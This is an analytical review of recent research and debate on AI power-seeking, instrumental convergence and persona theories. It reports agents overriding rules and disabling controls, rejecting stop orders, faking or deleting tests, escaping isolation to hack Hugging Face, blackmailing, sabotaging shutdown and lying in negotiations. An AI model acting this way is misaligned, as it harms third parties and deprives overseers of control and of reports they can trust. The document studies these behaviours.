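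Ten models each attempted eight variants of seven tasks three times, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, taking the shortcut in 17.0% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models combined. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases.

The variants change one thing at a time, which makes them more informative than the total. Each rate below comes from 210 runs.

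| Change to the task | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The official route no longer works | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| A permitted shortcut is no longer useful | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| The rules are vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| The task becomes critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The drop from 8.1% to 0.5% is the closest of these results to a test of whether consequences drive the behaviour. The rules permit the shortcut in both variants, so respect for rules can't explain the difference. The agents used the shortcut mainly when it helped with the task. An agent replaying a recorded routine would not change its behaviour when the shortcut stopped being useful.

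Raising the stakes had no effect, but this is only weak evidence that the agents don't weigh pros and cons. The official route was open in those runs, and agents completed 98.9% of the tasks across all variants with an open route. Higher stakes make success more valuable by either route, so they give a planner no new reason to prefer the shortcut. The comparison would be more informative if the official route were blocked in both versions.

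Models differed when they could not finish a task by permitted means. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both cut costs and asked for an extension, but the team was still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In Carlsmith's terms, the two models differ in how much they dislike the means, or in how bad they consider an unfinished task.

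The researchers classified the transcripts of the 86 cases with help from three models, including one of the ten being tested, and found a shortcut aimed at completing the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant rule. The researchers also repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes separately cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent of the policy, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck.

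These agents used resources and disabled controls as means to an end, as instrumental convergence describes. But the end was the user's task, and 18 of the 86 cases came from test variants that allowed the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users, though they can't observe the models' underlying goals or rule out that the agents were playing a role. An agent's taking a useful step for one task doesn't establish that it would seek the same kind of power for most tasks.

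### Agents with little need for power

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer and counted any attempt to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the work required. For example, an agent might set up secure logins as instructed but also add a key that lets it back in later.

Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks, ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. A judging model flagged 51 of these (1.82%), and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. After correction, the rates for individual models were between 0% and 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, which the researchers attribute partly to confusion, since it often started the next task in the queue before receiving instructions.

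To check that their method could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can recognize flagrant cases, but it was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and subtle cases are harder to recognize. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had not flagged and assumed it was right about the rest.

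In two of the conditions, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. With this warning alone the rate was 1.0%, compared with 2.0% without it, so there is no sign that the threat of termination led to power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by monitoring its pass rate and repairing earlier work, with the openly stated goal of getting above 70%. The judge could count this as self-preservation, although most employers would also want an employee on probation to behave this way.

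Partway through some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert with a valid code, telling the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers recorded this as resistance to changing goals and left it out of the power-seeking rate. The models said the alert might be forged. Claude called it social engineering because it arrived as a user's message, and the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message in the middle of a conversation. An agent that rejects a stop order because it doubts the sender needn't value its own survival or calculate anything about it, but the person trying to stop it still fails.

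Power-seeking was also more common on harder tasks. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Agents may seek more power when ordinary methods fail, as in the blocked version of *Instrumental Choices*. But a longer attempt also contains more actions that a judge could flag.

Several models cheated more readily than they sought power. GPT-5-mini, unable to build a piece of database software, wrote a fake program that returned the answers the tests expected. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling with a task for 15 turns. Grok 4 Fast rarely cheated, apparently because it usually gave up after four or five turns and never looked at the test files. The RLVR example would lead us to expect this kind of cheating, since persisting and looking at the tests both help a model pass. But Azarm and colleagues didn't vary the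 training, so they can't show that it caused the cheating.

### Systematic or scattered errors

The power-seeking argument assumes that when a system goes wrong, it goes wrong in a consistent direction. Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory predicts otherwise, and he is one of the researchers who, with Hägele, set out to measure it. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

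Suppose two robots should each stop at the 10-metre mark. The first always stops at 13 metres, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. The second stops at 7 or 13 metres with equal probability, so its average is right and its variance is 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first looks as if it is pursuing the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

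Researchers gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI risk, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, so the effect isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

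In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimization program step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

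Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² is 8 and variance is 2 in a smaller model, and both are 1 in a larger model, the share rises from 20% to 50%. A rising share is therefore not enough to support a critic's case against the power-seeking argument.

An agent can also get inconsistent results while pursuing the same aim. If it tries to repair a program thirty times and fails in thirty different ways, its goal may have been the same each time. Variance is therefore stronger evidence against the agent's ability to carry out a plan reliably, which is one of Carlsmith's agency conditions, than against its having a goal. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduces variance, but they point out that actions in the world often can't be undone, which rules out averaging them.

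The study's tasks had clear targets and, in the researchers' judgement, no significant mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that with such a mismatch, bias would dominate as models improve. So the study supports the expectation that present systems will often fail like faulty machinery. It doesn't cover the case that worries Russell, in which a capable system reliably pursues a badly specified objective.

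### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a systematic failure occurred outside any study of power-seeking. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity problems, in separate environments meant to isolate them. The agents found a way to exchange messages, shared their work and spent several days coordinating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some of the test problems were impossible to solve honestly.

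METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents were trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and nobody had told them to break into another company to do so.

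The agents gained unauthorized access to other people's computers in pursuit of a test score, a goal about as modest as getting a cup of coffee. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the incident "exactly what has been predicted". That is fair as far as the pattern goes, since the agents together kept to an aim for days, divided up the work and sought access because it would help. Whatever each network was doing inside, it is hard to deny that the system as a whole met the argument's condition of being a planner during the episode. The incident is better evidence than the agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own servers, because their owners asked them to do so.

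The incident also fits the controlled tests. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the most shortcuts when the official route was blocked, and an impossible problem has no official route. But the work assigned to these agents was already a form of hacking, so breaking in was a smaller step for them than it would have been for an agent managing a budget. A single incident also can't show how often agents behave this way.

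Mother Jones reports that some agents described "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", accepting failure on their own task so that the others could learn something. An agent with a built-in wish to survive would have been reluctant to do this. What these agents described fits Bostrom's account, in which survival matters only as a means and an agent should give it up when that serves its goal better. But one agent, according to the LessWrong copy of METR's report, judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

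The evidence about motives is limited. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack. Three investigators spent six days on site. The record was too large for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the model's analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. The agents' written reasoning may also not reliably show what caused their actions.

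As with other specification gaming, even a perfect record of the agents' actions wouldn't show whether they wanted reward, wanted to pass the test or only had a habit that training rewarded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR thinks such incidents require an inquiry into, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour.

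## 2025–2026: personas against consequentialist reasoning

Developers now train models to complete long tasks and reward them for the result, so critics of power-seeking arguments can no longer rely on the claim that a text predictor has no goals. They argue instead that a trained model acts from a humanlike character it learned from text, and doesn't choose its actions to serve a single goal. The dispute is now about how much of a model's behaviour comes from consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by working out which would best bring about an outcome.

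### Imitators that may turn back into optimizers

One early statement of the newer objection is AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay that the law professor Peter Salib co-wrote. It notes that the classic arguments date from a time when the most advanced machine learning did things like rank search results. Those arguments treat an AI system's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. The essay argues that a system that becomes intelligent by imitating people will probably also pick up roughly human goals.

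It also argues that, on the classic view, better reasoning should have come with a stronger tendency to maximize, yet language models learned to reason very well without becoming maximizers of any kind. It is hard to imagine one of them consuming the world to recount a pile of paperclips, and the essay says this "seems to refute" the worry about instrumental convergence. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that stops counting isn't the strict maximizer in Bostrom's example, and its behavior isn't evidence of what such a maximizer would do.

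A 2024 argument by Salib does address the inference. He pointed out that an AI system that builds a more capable successor can't be sure the successor will share its goals, a problem human developers also have. Suppose a system can achieve 50 units of its goal alone, while a successor would achieve 100 if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor achieves more on average only if the chance of a shared goal is above one half. Self-improvement and goal preservation are both on Bostrom's list of convergent means, and in this case they conflict. The argument doesn't affect the case for seeking survival or resources.

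The essay doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 start as imitators, but then go through training much like AlphaZero's, which produced strategies that people sometimes can't understand. The essay warns that if imitation made language models humanlike, this second phase may make them "swerve back in the other direction". The agents that broke into Hugging Face over a test score fit this warning better than they fit the claim that instrumental convergence no longer matters.

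Humanlike goals might not protect us either, since people with ordinary goals compete for scarce resources and sometimes go to war over them. The essay therefore proposes letting sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that they have more to gain from cooperation. This proposal is for systems that want resources, so the essay's view includes part of what instrumental convergence predicts, whether those systems want resources because people do or because resources are useful for most goals.

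### Amodei's "hidden assumption"

Amodei made the most prominent version of the objection in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects two opposite positions. The first, which he attributes to LeCun, is that AI systems will do what their developers train them to do and could no more go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner. Amodei answers that models have already deceived people, blackmailed fictional characters in tests and cheated on their tasks. The second position is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power.

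Amodei describes the case that power-seeking is inevitable as a claim about what models learn in training. In the argument he describes, developers train a model to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs, and gaining power helps with all of these. The model generalizes from this, either coming to seek power as such or working out in each new task that power would help. It then treats the real world as one more task. He thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such clean stories turn out to be wrong, especially stories about generalization over millions of training environments.

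That is a good reason to doubt this version of the argument, but not Bostrom's. The first time a capable enough planner needs power, it can work out that power would be useful, without having learned this in training.

Amodei then says that one of the argument's most important hidden assumptions is that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursues it in a clean, consequentialist way. He says Anthropic's research on introspection and personas has found that models are far more psychologically complex. They inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining, and later training seems to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goals.

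Some arguments for power-seeking don't assume a single goal. The employee in Carlsmith's example has several motives, including greed, scruples and fear of prison, and she still steals if her chance of success is high enough. Even the most pessimistic writers may not assume one. In *Foom and Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes reads Yudkowsky and some others as expecting superintelligent systems to behave like pure consequentialists, at least by default, but a commenter objected that Yudkowsky never says so.

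Amodei's claim about how models carry out their tasks is more damaging because it contradicts one of Carlsmith's conditions, that planning drives the model's behaviour. However many goals a system has, it could fail that condition if training had taught it a way of working that it follows even when another would get better results.

Amodei accepts a weaker version of the risk. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours, and that some will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models take on longer tasks. Some will also be destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where the aim is to eliminate the other players. It might also seek power because it has the personality of an "evil mastermind", rather than as a means to another goal.

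He compares the causes of such behaviour to traps hidden in the training process. If there are 300 traps and developers have a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Most missed traps might be harmless. But the calculation doesn't depend on any claim about what is useful for most goals, so this risk would remain even if instrumental convergence were refuted. Amodei says the other assumptions hidden in the simple story should also make us less worried about that story and more worried about behaviour nobody has predicted.

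### How training might select a character

A month later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, set out the persona account in more detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training (all the training that follows) refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They claim no originality and list *Simulators* among their predecessors. They mainly add evidence from post-trained models.

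On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose a model gives a 98% chance that the Assistant is well-meaning and a 2% chance that it is malicious. A well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. If training then rewards the Assistant for a program with a hole, the chance that it is malicious becomes

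(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 51%.

A second example raises it to 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the chance would have stayed at 2%.

Real models behave much like this. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same programs didn't have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. Amodei reports a similar result from environments that Anthropic uses for real training. Claude cheated after being told not to, and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had decided it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could.

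This is the best evidence for the persona account. Cheating was rewarded in both cases, but only one led to wider misbehaviour, which is hard to explain if models simply learn to do what is rewarded.

Researchers have also found traces of these characters inside networks. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger when fine-tuning made the model misbehave. Amplifying the pattern increased misbehaviour, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. The same pattern is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found that the pattern marking a model as the Assistant already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

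In another experiment, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model's continuation described the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this, and think the goal came from stories about AI. Philosophers invented the paperclip maximizer to illustrate the power-seeking argument, and it is now also one of the characters a model can play.

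The Assistant can still pursue goals. Marks and colleagues ask whether the persona is the source of an AI assistant's agency, by which they mean having preferences about the future and reasoning about how to satisfy them. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Marks and colleagues also say that if we know Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it won't want anyone to retrain it to answer them. This applies Bostrom's point about goal preservation to a character with good values. The persona account therefore changes what we should expect a model to want, but it doesn't change the inference that a model that wants something will protect its means of getting it.

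A persona also might not account for everything the model does. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a probability problem, a task it likes, if a coin landed heads, and to plan a mass poisoning if it landed tails. They then had the model continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while across many versions of this test the pretrained model typically gave both results about equal odds. The Assistant wasn't speaking, so either its preferences had leaked into the rest of the text or the network itself had preferences, and in both cases the network is no longer purely a predictor.

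They describe several possible relations between the network and its characters. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. At the other, it has no more agency than an operating system. In between, it might contain a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, a model might have two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. The model would then deceive the user even though neither character lies, and studying the characters' motives wouldn't reveal the deception.

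Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to explain most of a model's agency. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing a learned character is simpler than building a new agent. But they note that reinforcement learning produced AlphaZero's skill at Go without any human examples, so agency that does not come from personas is possible. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to give such agency more opportunities to develop. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and it seems to them that the persona account did not become a worse guide. They do not measure this, however, and say they are unsure how complete the account is.

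### Which plans succeed, and which plans a system makes

In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one critic replied that instrumental convergence is a fact about which plans succeed, not a theory about the psychology of AI systems, and that it is familiar from economics, biology, computer security and any contest between people. The critic added that if it predicts little about today's models, that is because they aren't very powerful yet. Another reader quoted Yudkowsky, who says the danger comes from a search for plans "being strong and effective at all", whatever its details.

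Taking over the world may well produce more paperclips, but the fact that a plan would work doesn't cause anyone to carry it out. Many chess positions contain a winning sacrifice that neither player considers. Predicting a system's behaviour from which plans would succeed requires a premise about how the system finds and chooses its plans. The reader who quoted Yudkowsky recognized this, citing Turner's remark that developers pick from the space of agents that make plans, not from the space of plans. The reader added that the same facts about success influence which agents developers end up with. In this stronger form of the reply, developers who keep whatever gets results may select for systems that find such plans.

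The critic also argued that a system without convergent tendencies won't be powerful enough for what its makers want, and that even if one were, someone else could probably build a more powerful system without that restraint.

A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. The agent might recognize that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, but still respond to every request for code by thinking about code. Its reasoning isn't faulty, because training gave it a way of writing software rather than the aim of maximizing the probability that the software gets written. The defender called this "shaped cognition" and compared the agent to a person who finds an argument for seizing power logically sound but isn't moved by it.

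People show both kinds of thinking. To reach the Moon, they had to work out what would get them there. The defender cited research on expertise which finds that, in established fields, experts tend to see the right move immediately, while reasoning from consequences is slower, more error-prone and typical of novices. The critic thought such examples showed little, because failure and mediocrity have many causes. In his view, we learn more about consequentialism from fierce competition with few limits on time or resources.

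The programming agent is a counterexample to the claim that every capable system must act on each useful plan it can see. It doesn't show that shaped systems are safe, because training shapes whatever it rewards. A model that learned to look for the scoring program whenever a problem was hard would also have shaped cognition. Shaping should be most reliable on tasks that resemble the training tasks. On a new kind of problem, a system has to either work out something new or fail, and the defender admitted that even experts do some local reasoning about consequences.

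This exchange doesn't refute the reply about competition, which is that people may build a less restrained system because it is more powerful, even if a safer one would be good enough. But that reply is a forecast about developers, and the defender rightly treated it as a separate argument. He also said he wouldn't want to rely on his own argument to justify the risk of building a generally intelligent system.

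### Imitation and its limits

Byrnes accepted much of the objection in February 2026 but still reached a very pessimistic conclusion. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he notes that random actions almost never found a company or produce a new science, so a system that can do these things must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two ways work in practice. The system can imitate people who can do these things, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals.

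He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. Learning by search tends to make objectives ruthless. A system that learns this way can turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because lies that nobody notices aren't penalized.

To illustrate the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without any outside training data. He thinks today's models would fail because, without a way to test which new ideas work and are worth keeping, errors would build up. A system that did succeed would be shaped less and less by human text as the centuries passed. He concludes that either language models will remain imitators and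 some other kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will give them the full power of consequentialist search. He expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

Byrnes thinks the objection is largely right about current language models but irrelevant to the systems he worries about. His weakest premise is that RLVR contributes little to what current models can do, which must be true if imitation explains nearly all of their abilities. He cites several 2025 papers that play down RLVR's role. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older papers may soon stop applying.

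The same commenter asked whether a model could become a consequentialist and keep the humanlike goals it began with. People invented writing and science by pursuing results, and social instincts restrained most of them. Byrnes agrees that evolution gave people such instincts, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to give them to a machine that learns by search. Much of his disagreement with people who share Amodei's view is now about whether imitation can supply those instincts and whether they would survive much more reinforcement learning.

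### Domesticated machines

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent University, rejects the power-seeking argument more completely than Amodei does. In an essay for the website Human Progress, he says its proponents project the motives of evolved creatures onto machines. Natural selection gave animals goals that persist from one situation to the next, and nearly all of them depend on staying alive. By contrast, he says, a chess program's "goal" of winning is confined to one game.

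Some writers expect natural selection to act on AI systems too. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that competition between developers will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that AI development is more like the domestication of animals. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it, and that people choose which AI systems to copy, often for being obedient and friendly. Even in a ruthless market, it isn't clear that these choices would favour selfishness. Boudry makes an exception for systems that replicate without supervision, which could go feral as domestic animals do, and thinks governments should probably ban them.

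The domestication analogy is a better reply to Hendrycks than to Bostrom. Breeders can select only for traits they notice, which is how one breeder ended up with hens that killed their cage mates. Instrumental convergence also doesn't depend on the kind of survival instinct that natural selection produces. Boudry gives the example of an intelligent drone instructed to find a target and blow itself up, and says it has no instinct for self-preservation. That is true, but a drone that can plan has a reason to avoid being shot down on the way. Bostrom's thesis predicts that the drone will have this reason only until it reaches the target.

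Boudry recommends giving AI systems only conditional goals, which apply while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. He would add a clause that sets the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. This clause in the coffee robot's utility function would keep it from disabling its switch. But as Turner argued, a reward function doesn't necessarily become the system's goal, and in training the clause can penalize only the resistance that someone detects.

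In May 2026, Boudry wrote in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. This criticism is fair to Omohundro, who built goal pursuit into his definition of intelligence, but less fair to Carlsmith, who states the connection as a condition that a system may or may not meet.

### Role play or instrumental reasoning

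In one well-known test, Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to wipe it that afternoon, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled. Boudry calls this narrative continuation, because every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail and sympathetic colleagues discussed the shutdown as though it were the execution of a friend. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write rogue-AI text, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

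A reader of Human Progress's newsletter replied by citing a Palisade Research study that ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and some did so in up to 97% of trials even after being explicitly told not to interfere. Boudry answered that the same models complied when the wording changed, which he took as a sign of role play rather than a lasting wish to survive. The reader agreed that the models have no such wish. But he argued that if we say a model "cares" about answering a question, we should also say it "cares" about avoiding shutdown when it avoids shutdown to get the answer.

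Boudry is right that the behaviour depends on context, but a planner's behaviour does too. Carlsmith's employee, for example, steals at some odds and not at others. The important question is which changes in context affect the behaviour.

| What researchers change | If the model is playing a role | If it reasons about results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt reads like a thriller instead of a maintenance log, with the same options and odds | Resistance rises | Little changes |
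| Resistance no longer helps, but the story stays the same | Little changes | Resistance falls |
| Resistance works only by a method unlike anything in the training text | The model rarely finds it | A capable model may find it |

In the office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents mostly stopped taking a permitted shortcut once it no longer helped, which fits the right-hand column of the table. The experiments with insecure code fit the persona account, because changing what an action implied about the Assistant's character changed how the model behaved elsewhere. Both processes could operate in the same model. The table also can't distinguish them when the model plays the role of a skilled planner.

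Boudry has said he would be persuaded that a system has genuine goals if it showed long-term planning, instrumental reasoning, self-preservation, broad agency and dispositions that stay stable across contexts. He thinks a system would need all of these to take over the world, and denies only that they come automatically with intelligence. His standard is stricter than Carlsmith's conditions, which a system could meet during one long task without having stable dispositions outside it. Boudry himself warns against giving today's agents free access to email and bank accounts, and Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that role play can do real harm.

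Amodei responds differently to the complaint that such tests entrap models. He argues that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognize only afterwards. For example, a model might learn that it should obey people and not do certain bad things, then observe that many people do those things.

The role-play reading also applies to good behaviour. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone in a test may be playing the well-behaved assistant the test seems to call for. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour worsened.
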